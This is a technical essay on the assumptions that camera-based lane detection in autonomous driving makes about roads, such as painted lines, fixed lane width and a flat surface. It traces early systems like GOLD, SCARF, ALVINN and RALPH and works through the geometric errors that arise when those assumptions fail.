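# Structured-road assumptions in autonomous driving: what painted markings, constant lane width and simple road geometry buy, and what they cost in safety and transferability

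## Finding the lane with a camera, and four assumptions that make it easier

Lane detection is the task of finding where a lane runs and where the vehicle is within it. Cars that steer themselves along a road usually depend on it, and a forward-facing camera is one of the most common sensors used for it. The task is much easier if designers assume that the road has painted lines, that the lane has a constant width, that the surface is flat, or that bends follow a smooth curve. Each of these is a structured-road assumption, meaning a property of the road that the system takes as given instead of measuring. Many roads fit these assumptions, but cars also drive on many that do not.

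To steer, a system needs four quantities: its lateral offset (how far the car is from the middle of the lane), its heading (the angle between the car and the lane), the lane's width, and the curvature of the road ahead. McCall and Trivedi (2006), in *Video-Based Lane Estimation and Tracking for Driver Assistance*, tie three of them together in a short formula for the centre of the lane:

x(Z) = φ + θZ + CZ²

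Here Z is the distance ahead of the car, x is the sideways position of the lane's centre at that distance, φ is the offset, θ is the heading angle in radians, and C is the curvature term, which on a gentle bend equals half the actual curvature. The lane width then determines where the two boundaries lie on either side of this centre line.

To see why the last term matters, take a car in the exact middle of its lane, pointing straight along it, at the start of a bend with a radius of 500 metres. Thirty metres ahead, the lane's centre has moved sideways by 0.9 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so a system that missed the bend and held the wheel straight would cross the line in about a second at motorway speed. McCall and Trivedi estimate that the system must track the lane about 10 metres ahead for stable steering, and 30 to 40 metres or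 more ahead to warn the driver a second before the car leaves its lane at freeway speed.

### Why one picture is not enough

A camera records the direction from which light arrives but not the distance it has travelled. A lane 3 metres wide seen from 30 metres away therefore takes up the same width in the picture as a lane 3.5 metres wide seen from 35 metres. The shape of the road is ambiguous for the same reason. If two straight painted lines meet in the picture a little below the horizon, they could be parallel lines on a road that slopes downhill or converging lines on a flat road, and a single image is not enough to tell which.

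*Vision-based intelligent vehicles* (Bertozzi, Broggi and Fascioli, 2000), a survey of 1990s prototypes, lists the loss of depth among the drawbacks of working from one image, "unless specific assumptions are made". The passage is about obstacles, but the same geometry applies to lanes, so finding a lane's shape from one image also requires information from outside it. If the designer assumes the road is flat and knows where the camera sits above it, every pixel on the road corresponds to one point on the ground, and the lane's width can be calculated. Assuming the width instead gives some information about the road's slope.

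The problem has persisted since the 1990s. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) describes one solution, in which a neural network finds the lines in the image and inverse perspective mapping then projects them onto the ground. This mapping resamples the image into an overhead view, assuming that the road is flat. *Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity* (2025) argues that real roads are not guaranteed to be flat. It also criticizes the alternative of estimating depth with a separate network, because depth errors can then accumulate in the lane estimate.

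### Structured and unstructured roads

A structured road has clear painted lane lines, regular width and smooth, engineered geometry. A marked motorway is the model case, with lines that run parallel for kilometres, gentle bends and gradual changes in slope. An unmarked country lane has almost none of these features. Its edge may be grass or gravel, its width changes with the hedges and ditches, and it rises and falls with the land. *Enhanced Vehicle Speed Detection Considering Lane Recognition Using Drone Videos in California* (2025) includes footage of a fairly clear example of each: the I-80 freeway, and a rural road in Winters, California, with no distinct lane markings and a single lane for traffic in both directions. On the rural road, it is unclear where in the lane a car should aim, because an oncoming car may be in the middle.

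Not everyone uses "structured" in this sense. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a dataset of drives recorded with several sensors, counts its suburban, industrial and urban routes as structured because buildings, signs and markings are constantly in view. By that definition, a busy city street is structured even if its lanes change width at every junction. Speed limits on the structured routes are generally 60 km/h or lower, while those on the rural routes, which are largely dirt or gravel, go up to 80 km/h. A road with fewer visual cues for a camera can therefore also leave less time to detect them.

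Many roads fall between a motorway and a country lane. McCall and Trivedi photographed stretches within a few miles of one another and found solid lines, broken lines, round reflectors with no paint, a physical barrier marking the lane, and dark markings on pale pavement. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane keeping in cars already on the market, describes rural roads with faded or missing lines, uneven surfaces and little reflective material. It therefore seems safer to treat structure as varying from one stretch of road to another and from day to day.

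### The restriction to paint, and the four assumptions

By the end of the 1990s, camera-based lane detection usually relied on painted markings. Bertozzi and colleagues treat this as a more general restriction that most lane detection already accepted, and they leave it out of their table of assumptions. It is hard to decide which parts of an arbitrary scene are road, but a lane marking is a specific pattern that a program can search for in a single still image. Even so, shadows change how the road surface looks, and other vehicles hide the lines. A few groups built systems for completely unstructured roads. Two of these, SCARF and PVR III, used colour cameras but still relied on the assumption that the road was all one colour.

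Within the restriction to paint, Bertozzi and colleagues set out four further assumptions that help the search or speed it up. Their gains and costs, somewhat reworded, are these:

| Assumption | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| The markings lie in a small part of the image ("focus of attention") | Less image to analyse; fast, real-time processing; cheap hardware | Unsuitable for large features; the choice of region is critical |
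| The lane has a fixed width | A sharper search, for parallel lines only; resists shadows and hidden markings | Does not match roads whose lane width varies |
| The road follows a known shape | Resists shadows and hidden markings; makes the geometry easier to reconstruct and the car easier to control | Complex equations to fit; heavy computation; fails if the road does not match the model |
| The surface or slope is known in advance | Simple conversion from pixels to positions on the road | Often untrue in practice, for instance where the road is not flat; needs approximation or recalibration |

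The simplest way to reduce computation is to search only part of the image. The experimental vehicles LAKE and SAVE examined only the nearest 12 metres of road, where the designers could assume that no other car was in the way. This was enough to steer on highways and on ramps with a radius as tight as 50 metres. ARGO, a test car from the University of Parma, searched near where it had found markings in the previous image. This saves a lot of computation when the previous result is right, but if it is wrong, the program searches the wrong part of the next image and may well mistake something there for a marking.

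The survey's table assumes a constant lane width, but its text also allows the width to vary smoothly. Either assumption lets the program predict one marking from the other, so it can still estimate the lane when a parked truck covers the left-hand marking. McCall and Trivedi accept the width assumption for most stretches of highway but reject it for city driving and near merging lanes and off-ramps. They reasonably add that a dependable estimate is especially desirable when merging.

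Unlike the other three assumptions, assuming a road shape can make the computation heavier. Research groups at the Universität der Bundeswehr in Munich and at Daimler-Benz modelled the markings as clothoids, curves whose curvature changes linearly with distance along them, so that two parameters were enough to locate the markings completely. Others used parabolas. The main benefit is robustness, because a program can use the expected curve to bridge gaps where shadow hides the paint. But fitting the curve takes processing power, and the method fails completely on a road that does not follow it.

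Different systems use the fourth assumption, that the road is flat, at different stages. Most systems in the survey found the markings first, then used the assumption to turn pixels into distances and curvature. Carnegie Mellon University's RALPH and Parma's GOLD also used it during the search, because they looked for markings in an overhead view that is accurate only if the road is flat. A hill makes the measurements inaccurate in either design. In an overhead view, it also makes parallel markings no longer look parallel, so the width assumption begins to fail too.

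The table contains no numbers, so it doesn't show how much slope is too much or how far the width may drift before the estimate becomes dangerous. Its entries are the judgements of people who had built such systems and read about many others. McCall and Trivedi's list, from six years later, is slightly different. It keeps width and surface, adds a consistent road texture, and makes the appearance and placement of markings a separate assumption. That last change seems correct, because a system that looks only for paint assumes the paint is there, whatever else it measures. McCall and Trivedi also warn that a critical failure in such systems "could prove disastrous".

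### Why speed and cost mattered so much

In the 1990s these assumptions were necessary. An image contains a large amount of data, and Bertozzi and colleagues observe that the rate at which a computer can process images limits how fast the vehicle can go. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second. If the computer processes 25 images a second, the usual camera rate in Europe, the car moves 1.2 metres between one estimate and the next. At 5 images a second it moves 6 metres, which is half the viewing distance of a system that looks only 12 metres ahead.

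A more powerful computer would have helped, and some laboratories used one. Carnegie Mellon's NavLab I carried a MasPar MP-2, a massively parallel machine, but such hardware was too expensive for a family car. Bertozzi and colleagues wanted the finished system to cost no more than 10% of the vehicle's price, or €2,000 for a €20,000 car. They ruled out expensive processors and concluded that the hardware had to be either off-the-shelf or purpose-built and cheap. An assumption that let the system ignore most of the image was valuable because it reduced the computing power needed.

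In their closing pages, they say that computing power no longer seemed to be the problem and that poor images were, citing glare, wet roads and tunnels. Some of the assumptions did weaken as computers improved, but the flat-road assumption also made up for the depth missing from a camera image, which faster processors cannot supply. *Monocular 3D Lane Detection via Structure Uncertainty-Aware Network with Curve-Point Queries* (2025) still calls idealised assumptions common in the field, and names two learned detectors, 3D-LaneNet and CLGO, that rely on flat ground.

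### Who is responsible when an assumption fails

How dangerous a false assumption is depends partly on what the driver is supposed to be doing. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch it throughout, correct it and handle whatever it leaves undone. A lane keeping system that steers continuously but doesn't control speed is Level 1. According to ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a system that only nudges the car back at the last moment falls outside the levels because its intervention is momentary.

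The level specifies how driving is divided between the human and the system, and very little else. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (November 2026) describes a Mercedes system that drives from door to door through cities under supervision. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, a label that can also apply to a motorway lane-centring system from years earlier.

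A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which it is designed to work, including the kind of road it requires. These conditions can also cover weather, place and time of day; one example in *J3016* specifies good lane markings and no construction. Rivian, an American carmaker, still required lane markings when it extended hands-free steering at the end of 2025 from 135,000 miles of road to more than 3.5 million in the United States and Canada, a 26-fold increase. According to its *New Software* announcement, drivers can engage the feature "if the lane lines are clearly marked". The system is still Level 2 and the driver must keep watching the road, as Jalopnik's *Rivian's New Level 2 Hands-Free System Works On Any Road With Lines* points out. Its limits include roundabouts, sharp turns and temporary lanes that road crews mark out with cones, according to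 Rivian Roamer, a website that reproduces the company's release notes.

Automatic control may end when conditions go wrong. Either the system or the human can start this disengagement. *J3016* gives the example of a camera fault that stops a steering feature from detecting lane markings reliably. The feature switches off, and the driver must take over steering at once. The change is abrupt, but a message on the console does alert the driver.

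A silent failure gives no such notice. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term for any case where an automated vehicle fails without an explicit alert, including when it has reached a limit that it cannot recognise. In lane detection, this means a wrong lane estimate that the system neither detects nor reports. Structured-road assumptions can easily produce such errors. A program that looks for two parallel lines 3.5 metres apart may find a tar seam and the edge of a shadow about that far apart, and return a lane that looks normal. The term "system failure" in *J3016* may not cover these errors, because it excludes brief lapses at Level 1 or 2 that come from an inherent limit of the design. A car can therefore misread the road while all its components work.

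Anyone choosing among these assumptions, or deciding whether a product may rely on them, therefore has to start by listing the ones the system makes, including the assumption that the road has painted markings. The next step is to calculate how far each assumption would throw off the lane estimate on a road where it is false, since a one-metre error is much more serious than a ten-centimetre one. Then come tests on real roads, including places where the calculation predicts large errors. Only after that does it make sense to choose a remedy, such as detecting the failure, a design that assumes less, better paint or a map, or a rule that keeps the car off certain roads. A team that chooses the remedy first may repaint a hundred kilometres of line when the system's errors came mainly from hills.

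## Deciding what to look for: painted lines or the road surface

The first assumption is that the road has painted lines. A lane detector can look for these lines or for the road surface between them, but it can easily find something else. *Perception for Outdoor Navigation* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1990) describes the first road follower built by a group at Carnegie Mellon University. The program searched for strong, parallel edges pointing in roughly the right direction. It worked very well on clearly marked sidewalks. On a bicycle path among trees, however, the strongest edges at some times of day were the shadows of the trunks, which also ran parallel to the path, and the program followed them.

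Carnegie Mellon later built separate programs for marked and unmarked roads. The University of Parma in Italy chose to look for painted lines, and its software is worth following in detail because the group published almost every step.

### How GOLD finds a painted line

The GOLD (Generic Obstacle and Lane Detection) software steered Parma's ARGO. In *Experiments in Robotics for Intelligent Road Vehicles*, Bertozzi, Broggi and colleagues describe the version that resulted from ARGO's 1998 tour of Italian highways.

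The University of Parma's GOLD program starts with inverse perspective mapping, which converts the camera image into an overhead view. A painted line narrows towards the horizon in the camera image, but in the overhead view it is a nearly vertical stripe of constant width, so one test works everywhere in the picture. If the obstacle detector has already found a vehicle, the program leaves that area out, which the GOLD project page says avoids mistaking part of the obstacle for a marking.

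The next step is the pattern test, which the University of Parma's *Lane Markings Detection* describes as a search for dark-bright-dark patterns of a given size. The program compares each pixel with one to its left and one to its right, both at a fixed distance, and produces a grey image of likely markings. Paint should be brighter than both neighbours. Because markings run vertically in the overhead view, the program then strengthens bright pixels that line up in that direction. Finally, it decides whether each pixel is part of a marking using an adaptive threshold, a cut-off based on the surrounding 3 × 3 block of pixels.

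The program then turns the scattered "yes" pixels into lines. It links pixels that touch, including diagonally, into chains, and approximates each chain with a polyline (a few straight segments joined end to end). It starts with one segment between the chain's two ends. If the chain lies too far to the side of that segment's midpoint, the program replaces the segment with two that meet on the chain, and repeats this until the fit is good enough.

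The program keeps a polyline only if all its end points lie within a strip around the line found in the previous image. It tries to join the remaining polylines across gaps if they point in similar directions, are not too far apart and do not overlap lengthwise. It then scores the results, penalising lines that are short, do not span the whole view or change direction sharply. It takes the highest-scoring line on each side as the marking. If that line is too short, the program extends it with a straight line near the car and a parabola farther away.

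Finally, GOLD compares the two lines with a model of a standard road. The two lines should be almost parallel, with a small allowance for the car's movement and for slopes. The line with the higher quality score has more influence on the result, and if one is missing, the program uses the other alone. Bertozzi and colleagues show this working in tunnels, at road works and on stretches without paint. They give example images but no error rate, so we can't tell how often the program failed there.

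### The pattern test on eight pixels

One simple version of the test the Parma group describes subtracts each neighbour's brightness from the pixel's own. If both differences are positive, the score is their sum; otherwise it is zero. Each invented row below is a strip of eight pixels from an overhead view. The painted line is two pixels wide, and the neighbours are two pixels away on either side of the pixel being scored.

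| Row | Brightness of pixels 1 to 8 | Scores of pixels 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh paint in sun | 80, 80, 80, 160, 160, 80, 80, 80 | 0, 160, 160, 0 |
| Fresh paint in shade | 40, 40, 40, 80, 80, 40, 40, 40 | 0, 80, 80, 0 |
| Wide pale patch | 80, 80, 130, 130, 130, 130, 80, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Worn paint on rough asphalt | 84, 78, 86, 90, 84, 82, 88, 80 | 4, 20, 0, 0 |
| Narrow pale repair strip | 80, 80, 80, 130, 130, 80, 80, 80 | 0, 100, 100, 0 |

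In the first row, pixel 4 is 80 units brighter than both pixel 2 and pixel 6, so it scores 160. A single brightness limit would fail because the shaded paint in the second row is exactly as bright as the sunlit asphalt in the first. Comparing neighbours still works because that paint is brighter than the asphalt beside it. The wide patch scores nothing because every pixel in it has a neighbour that is just as bright.

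On worn paint, one of the two painted pixels disappears and the other scores 20, an eighth of its value when fresh. A lower cut-off would keep it, but would also let in more of the asphalt's texture. The repair strip is harder to deal with because it scores 100, more than genuine paint in the shade, so no single cut-off can accept the shaded paint and reject the strip. An adaptive threshold doesn't solve this either, since the strip contrasts with its surroundings just as paint does. Tar is normally darker than the road and scores zero, but a seam that reflects low sun can be brighter than the road and be mistaken for paint in the same way. The dark markings on pale pavement that McCall and Trivedi photographed score zero even though they are real markings.

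The later steps can catch the mistake if the strip is far from the previous line. But if it starts right beside a line that is fading out, it may fall within the area that the program searches, and it is likely to be longer and straighter than the remaining paint. The scoring rules favour both qualities. GOLD also chooses a continuous line over a broken one beside it, which makes sense for paint but could lead it to choose a seam over a broken painted line. This is a deduction from the published rules, not a reported incident, but such a silent failure is plausible.

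Brightness has not gone away as a cue. *A Luminance-Based Lane Marking Candidate Quality Assessment*, from 2025, still uses it to grade possible markings.

### From 256 processors to one PC

The Parma group tested an early lane detector on a Connection Machine CM-2, a large parallel computer, and then moved it to PAPRICA, a special-purpose computer. PAPRICA has a 16 × 16 array of simple processors that carry out the same instruction on different pixels at once. The pattern test suits such a machine because each pixel's score is independent of the others. In *Vision-Based Road Detection in Automotive Systems*, Broggi and Bertè argue that many slow, simple processors would cost less and use less power than the laboratory supercomputers that some rival systems needed.

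Their account also describes a change of method on this hardware. The version installed in MOB-LAB, an earlier Italian test vehicle, searched for strong edges in the ordinary camera image and stretched a template of the road to fit them. It took 150 to 180 milliseconds per image, mostly to shrink the picture before the search. It worked when the paint was clear but had trouble with patches of shadow or sunlight. A later laboratory version searched for bright stripes in the overhead view instead, which solved the shadow problem and took less than 100 milliseconds. PAPRICA had a hardware extension designed for the resampling, so the better test accounts for only part of the gain in speed. Both versions depended on paint, and a vehicle covering the markings could still make the template fitting fail.

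*GOLD* (Bertozzi and Broggi, 1998) reports 10 results a second for lanes and obstacles together, on roads with painted markings. At 80 km/h, the MOB-LAB vehicle's top test speed, it travels 2.2 metres between results.

ARGO no longer needed special hardware and ran on an ordinary PC with one 200 MHz Pentium MMX processor and 32 megabytes of memory. Bertozzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that it processed up to 25 pairs of images a second after the group rewrote parts of the program in assembly language to use the processor's multimedia instructions. The weak point was the cameras, which were videophone models at about $100 each. When the car left a tunnel, the images were completely saturated for 100 to 200 milliseconds, so at 100 km/h it travelled 3 to 6 metres without a usable picture.

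### Classifying the road surface by colour

Carnegie Mellon's SCARF (Supervised Classification Applied to Road Following) did not need painted lines. It classified every pixel as road or surroundings and found the road-shaped area that best matched the result. It then used the pixels inside and outside that area to update the colours it used to classify each, which let it adapt to gradual changes in light.

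SCARF typically kept four colour classes for the road, such as dry asphalt, wet patches, shaded pavement and leaves, and four for the surroundings. Thorpe and Kanade give the score that decides which class j a pixel belongs to. Apart from a constant that is the same for all classes, it is:

score = ln(Nⱼ/N) − ½ ln|Cⱼ| − ½ (x − mⱼ)ᵀ Cⱼ⁻¹ (x − mⱼ)

Here x contains the pixel's red, green and blue values and a measure of texture. The class has average values mⱼ, a covariance matrix Cⱼ that describes how much they vary, and a share Nⱼ/N of the sampled pixels. The last term penalises a pixel for being far from the class average, but less so if the class is varied. Suppose brightness is the only feature, and asphalt averages 100 with a standard deviation of 4, while grass averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20. If the two classes are equally common, a pixel at 109 counts as grass, although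 its value is closer to the asphalt average, because asphalt is so uniform that 9 units is a large deviation.

Each pixel then votes for every possible road that would contain it, with little weight given to pixels whose class is uncertain. Dry leaves, for example, lie both on the road and beside it, so they hardly affect the outcome. SCARF models the road as a triangle in the image with its tip on the horizon and a base of fixed width, which leaves only the position of the tip and the lean of the triangle unknown. Because so many pixels vote on just two unknowns, SCARF could tolerate many misclassified pixels.

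SCARF did not rely on painted lines, but it still needed a nearly straight road of known width. Broggi and Bertè report that detection fails if the road bends sharply or its width changes. The surface also has to differ from its surroundings in colour or texture. The way SCARF updates its colours adds another risk. If it places the road partly on the grass, it will take some of the road colours it uses for the next image from grass.

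The results were good, but they were demonstrations. SCARF drove the NavLab van along bicycle paths, dirt and gravel roads, and suburban streets without lines. The most difficult was a dirt road through a forest, which differed from the forest floor mainly in having fewer leaves. A related program, UNSCARF, grouped similar pixels into regions without first storing road colours, then searched for a set of regions shaped like a road. The road still had to differ visibly from its surroundings and have a recognisable shape.

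### Learning to steer, and using whatever runs along the road

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network), also from Carnegie Mellon, used a small neural network to produce a steering angle directly from an image, typically 30 × 32 pixels, without locating the road. To train it, a person drove the van while the program recorded images and the driver's steering. Pomerleau reports in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that training took under five minutes.

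A competent driver stays in the lane and so provides few examples of how to get back into it. ALVINN generated more examples by shifting each recorded image to one side and changing the steering angle to one that would bring the van, NavLab, back. This worked well enough for ALVINN to drive NavLab at its top speed of about 20 mph.

ALVINN relied on the road ahead resembling the road it trained on. It could learn very different roads, with or without paint, but each needed its own training. It had no adjustable lane-width parameter, so, as Thorpe and Kanade explain, there was no way to specify that a second road was just like the first but twice as wide. They found ALVINN the hardest of their road followers to combine with other software because it produced steering commands rather than a road position.

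*Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes a system called RALPH that calculates the car's position in its lane in three steps. It samples the image to produce an overhead view, determines the road's curvature, and determines how far the car is from the lane's centre. To find the curvature, RALPH tries several possible values, straightens the overhead view according to each, and keeps the one that gives the sharpest vertical stripes.

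For the last step, Pomerleau's *System and method for estimating lateral position*, a patent filed in 1995, describes adding up the pixel values in each column to get a profile of the road's brightness from left to right. The program compares this profile with one recorded when the vehicle was centred on a straight road. The sideways shift that gives the best match is the vehicle's offset.

A profile of this kind can use the edge of the pavement, a worn wheel track or a line of oil drips as well as paint. It can also detect features too faint to find by testing single pixels. Suppose a feature is 5 units brighter than the road, and random variation in each pixel has a standard deviation of 10. The variation hides the feature in a single row. Summed over 100 rows, the feature adds 500 to its column, while the random variation adds only about 100 because most of it cancels out.

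RALPH therefore assumes less about what the feature is, but the feature must still stay at the same lateral position on the road. RALPH can use a repair strip that runs beside the lane for a kilometre, but one that drifts across the lane would cause errors. The column sums also require a flat road and the correct curvature; otherwise the feature spreads over several columns. The arithmetic is mostly addition, and the method worked in extensive road tests, including a coast-to-coast drive (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996, *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering*).

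### Finding a road by where its edges meet

A dirt track may be the same colour as its surroundings and have no clean edge. Perspective still helps, because straight parallel lines on flat ground appear to meet at one vanishing point. Carnegie Mellon's YARF (Yet Another Road Follower), a program for marked roads, used this to find its initial position before tracking began. It divided the image into four to seven horizontal bands, so that a curved road could have a slightly different vanishing point in each, and searched each band for converging edges. In one example it found both white lines and the double yellow line, but also a tree shadow that ran parallel to the road.

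Kong, Audibert and Ponce, in *General road detection from a single image*, later developed the idea for roads with no paint. Their program measures the direction of the texture at each pixel, such as the direction of wheel ruts, with filters at 36 orientations and 5 scales. It discards pixels without a clear direction. The rest vote for possible vanishing points, and the angle by which a pixel may miss a candidate point is at most:

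5° / (1 + 2d)

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the point, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. At d = 0.03 the limit is nearly 5°, and at d = 0.3 it is about 3°. Earlier methods gave every vote equal weight, which favoured points high in the image because more pixels lay below them. The stricter limit for distant pixels and the counting of votes only from nearby pixels both reduce this bias. The program then draws 29 rays from the winning point, 5° apart, and picks the first road border by looking for consistent texture along a ray and a difference in colour across it. It finds the second border in a similar way.

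Kong and colleagues tested the program on 1,003 road images and found it effective in difficult conditions. It assumes that part of the road is straight and that enough texture runs along it. It also filters each image at 180 combinations of orientation and scale, which takes a lot of computation. It outputs the road's borders, so on a two-way road it doesn't identify which half to drive in.

### Was paint the cheaper target?

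The published timings seem to offer an answer, but they come from very different machines.

| System and target | Computer | Time per image | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARF, surface colour | Warp, a ten-processor parallel machine | 3 s, including vehicle control | Thorpe and Kanade |
| LANELOK (General Motors), lane markings | VAX 8600 | 3 s | Thorpe and Kanade |
| ALVINN, learned steering | Warp | About 0.1 s | Broggi and Bertè |
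| GOLD, markings and obstacles | PAPRICA | 0.1 s | Bertozzi and Broggi |
| GOLD, markings and obstacles | 200 MHz Pentium MMX | 0.04 s | Bertozzi |

The times in the table don't show whether painted lines or the road surface is faster to detect, because the systems used different computers and image sizes. A paint detector and a surface detector tie for the slowest time. SCARF ran about ten times faster on the Warp than on a Sun 3 workstation, a bigger difference than many of those between methods.

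Counting arithmetic operations is a fairer way to compare GOLD and SCARF. The simple version of GOLD's pattern test needs two subtractions per pixel, or about 131,000 for a 256 × 256 image. SCARF compares each pixel with eight classes using four values. Done directly, this takes around 160 multiplications per pixel, or 614,000 for a reduced image of 60 × 64. GOLD's test can therefore cover 17 times as many pixels with about a fifth of the operations. Both totals leave out a lot of work, including the overhead view and line-joining in GOLD and the voting and colour updates in SCARF, but they still support the claim that paint took less computation to find than road colour.

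Painted lines were not necessarily the target that took the least computation to find. Each hidden unit in ALVINN's network needs one multiplication per input pixel, or 960 for a 30 × 32 image, so even thirty units would need fewer than 29,000 in the first layer. Training was originally the slow stage, taking eight-hour overnight runs on the Warp until the group switched to learning from a live driver. GOLD's extra arithmetic produced the position of two lines, which an engineer can check and other software can use.

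The savings in sensors were smaller. GOLD's pattern test needs only brightness, so a single monochrome camera is enough to find lanes (ARGO's second camera was for obstacles), while SCARF needed colour. The difference between monochrome and colour cameras affected the price in the 1990s, but it is a weak reason for choosing painted lines today.

None of these systems needed people to label thousands of images by hand, so labelling effort gave neither approach an advantage. GOLD had no training stage, SCARF labelled its own pixels, and ALVINN used the driver's steering as its training signal. Labelling effort became a serious consideration only with the much larger networks that came later.

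The advantage of looking for paint seems weakest in engineering effort. GOLD's pattern test is simple, but the system adds rules for continuity, gaps, length and parallelism, and somebody had to choose the limits for each. YARF needed different detectors for different paint. It found white lines with a fast filter that took four additions or subtractions per step, and yellow lines by their hue, though its developers discovered that some grass has almost the same hue as yellow paint. ALVINN avoided most of this work but needed new training for each kind of road.

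How much a team saves by looking for painted lines also depends on where the vehicle has to go. Thorpe and Kanade did not believe that one perception system could handle every road, which is why NavLab had SCARF for unmarked roads and YARF for marked ones. If the whole route has good paint, a team can leave out the surface detector. If the last two kilometres are a gravel track, the team has to build both detectors and a reliable way to choose between them.

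## Assuming a known lane width and a flat road

After a program detects the lane markings, it has to convert pixels into metres, usually by assuming a flat road, a known lane width or both. If either assumption is false, the resulting error in the lane estimate can be calculated with simple geometry.

### From pixels to metres

Take a camera at height h above a flat road, pointing straight along it. The camera, the road directly below it and a point on the road ahead form a right-angled triangle. If the point appears at an angle a below the horizon, its distance Z satisfies tan a = h/Z. For small angles, tan a is almost equal to a in radians, so:

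Z = h/a

A point a distance Z ahead that appears at a small angle b to the right of straight ahead lies a distance X = Zb to the right. The program calculates such angles by dividing pixel distances in the image by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.3 metres above the road, a point on the road 40 metres ahead appears 32.5 pixels below the horizon, and a 3.6-metre lane there is 90 pixels wide.

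Markó, Kőrös and Unger (2024), in *Inverse Perspective Mapping Correction for Aiding Camera-Based Autonomous Driving Tasks*, give the general version for a camera pointing in any direction. They treat each pixel (u, v) as a ray leaving the camera:

r(λ) = λK⁻¹(u, v, 1)ᵀ

The matrix K contains the focal length and the centre of the image, and λ sets how far along the ray a point lies. The program finds λ by calculating where the ray meets the flat road, using the camera's known position and orientation.

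Inverse perspective mapping applies this to the whole view. The program lays a regular grid over the road, works out which pixel shows each cell, and copies that pixel's brightness into an overhead view. The overhead view can be much smaller than the original image. Collado, Hilario and colleagues, in *Adaptative Road Lanes Detection and Classification*, reduced a 640 × 480 image to an overhead view of 256 × 128, about a ninth as many pixels. The overhead view is less precise at greater distances. In the example above, one row of pixels in the original image covers about 8 centimetres of road at 10 metres and 1.2 metres at 40 metres.

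Assuming a flat road also helps remove false detections. McCall and Trivedi use the car's speed to predict where a round reflector on the road should appear next. If a bright spot moves differently, their program discards it, since it is probably something like a glint on another vehicle.

### Half a degree of pitch

The weak point of the calculation is the angle a, which depends on the program's estimate of where the horizon is. Pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the car and its camera, moves the horizon in the image. Collado and colleagues say that hard braking and dips in the road cause pitch, which they call the most critical of the camera's settings.

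Take the point 40 metres away again, seen from 1.3 metres up. It is 1.86 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose rises by half a degree and the program doesn't know, the point seems to be 2.36 degrees below the horizon, and the program puts it 31.5 metres away. If the nose dips by half a degree, the angle shrinks to 1.36 degrees and the distance grows to 54.7 metres. The lane's apparent width changes in the same proportion:

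| True distance | Nose up 0.5°: distance and lane width | Nose down 0.5°: distance and lane width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.4 m, 3.4 m | 10.7 m, 3.9 m |
| 20 m | 17.6 m, 3.2 m | 23.1 m, 4.2 m |
| 40 m | 31.5 m, 2.8 m | 54.7 m, 4.9 m |
| 60 m | 42.8 m, 2.6 m | 100 m, 6.0 m |

The true lane width is 3.6 metres throughout. If the camera has an unmodelled pitch of δ radians, positive when the nose is up, the program calculates a distance of Z/(1 + Zδ/h), where Z is the true distance and h is the camera height. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the flat-road assumption is far safer for steering on the nearest 10 metres than for predicting the road at 40. An error in camera height has a milder effect. If a full boot lowers the camera by 5 centimetres, every calculated distance is 4% too long.

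A change of slope ahead causes errors, but a constant slope does not, because the car tilts with the road. If the road is level for 20 metres and then climbs at 2%, it is 0.4 metres higher at the 40-metre point. The program places that point 57.8 metres away and estimates the lane to be 5.2 metres wide. If the road drops at 2% instead, the program estimates a distance of 30.6 metres and a lane width of 2.8 metres. A 2% change of slope, which a driver would hardly notice, therefore causes slightly larger errors than half a degree of pitch.

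McCall and Trivedi warn that a change of elevation on a curve makes the curvature estimate wrong. In the same example, the program overestimates the road's length and sideways displacement by the same factor, so it overestimates the radius by that factor too. Using the 40-metre point alone, it would estimate the radius of a 500-metre bend on the climbing road as 720 metres. A car that steered for the gentler bend would be nearly 0.3 metres too far towards the outside after 30 metres.

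Even a flat test surface and a carefully levelled camera don't guarantee accurate distance estimates. Markó, Kőrös and Unger placed traffic cones and tape at measured distances and compared those distances with a program's estimates. With a 2.1 mm lens, the program estimated 5 metres as 4.20, 10 metres as 9.33 and 30 metres as 50.72. With a 4 mm lens, it estimated 25 metres as 21.86 in the middle of the image and 19.10 near the edge. They conclude that adjusting the camera model can't remove all of the error. However, a small camera tilt, combined with either an assumed camera height about a fifth too low or a wrong focal length, would reproduce the 2.1 mm estimates quite closely. Ordinary calibration error may therefore explain more of the problem than they suggest.

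### What a known width adds

A known width narrows the search for markings. Nan, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Lane Boundary Detection with Spatial-Temporal Knowledge Filtering*, find all the straight segments in the camera image. They then discard any segment that doesn't cross another near the lane's vanishing point, which they place where most of the segments cross. Some of the remaining segments run parallel to the lane but don't bound it, such as the sides of a painted arrow.

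The program assumes that the neighbouring lanes are as wide as the car's own and keeps only segments close to a predicted boundary. The permitted band is three-sixteenths of the lane's width, or just under 0.7 metres for a 3.6-metre lane. The program also falls back on the boundaries from earlier images if a new lane width is less than 0.7 times or more than 1.6 times the running average.

These limits catch only gross errors. If the average corresponds to 3.6 metres, any lane between about 2.5 and 5.8 metres wide passes. Tighter limits would reject more false lines, but also real lanes whose width has changed. Width is still a useful check in systems built on neural networks. *Lane detection using lane boundary marker network with road geometry* describes using parallel boundaries and fixed widths to validate the lanes the network detects and predict those it misses.

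A known width can also reveal pitch. Suppose the program measures a lane as 4.9 metres wide at an apparent distance of 54.7 metres, but the designer knows it is 3.6 metres wide. The true distance must be 54.7 × 3.6/4.9, or about 40 metres. At that distance the road should appear 1.86 degrees below the horizon instead of 1.36, so the car's nose is down by half a degree.

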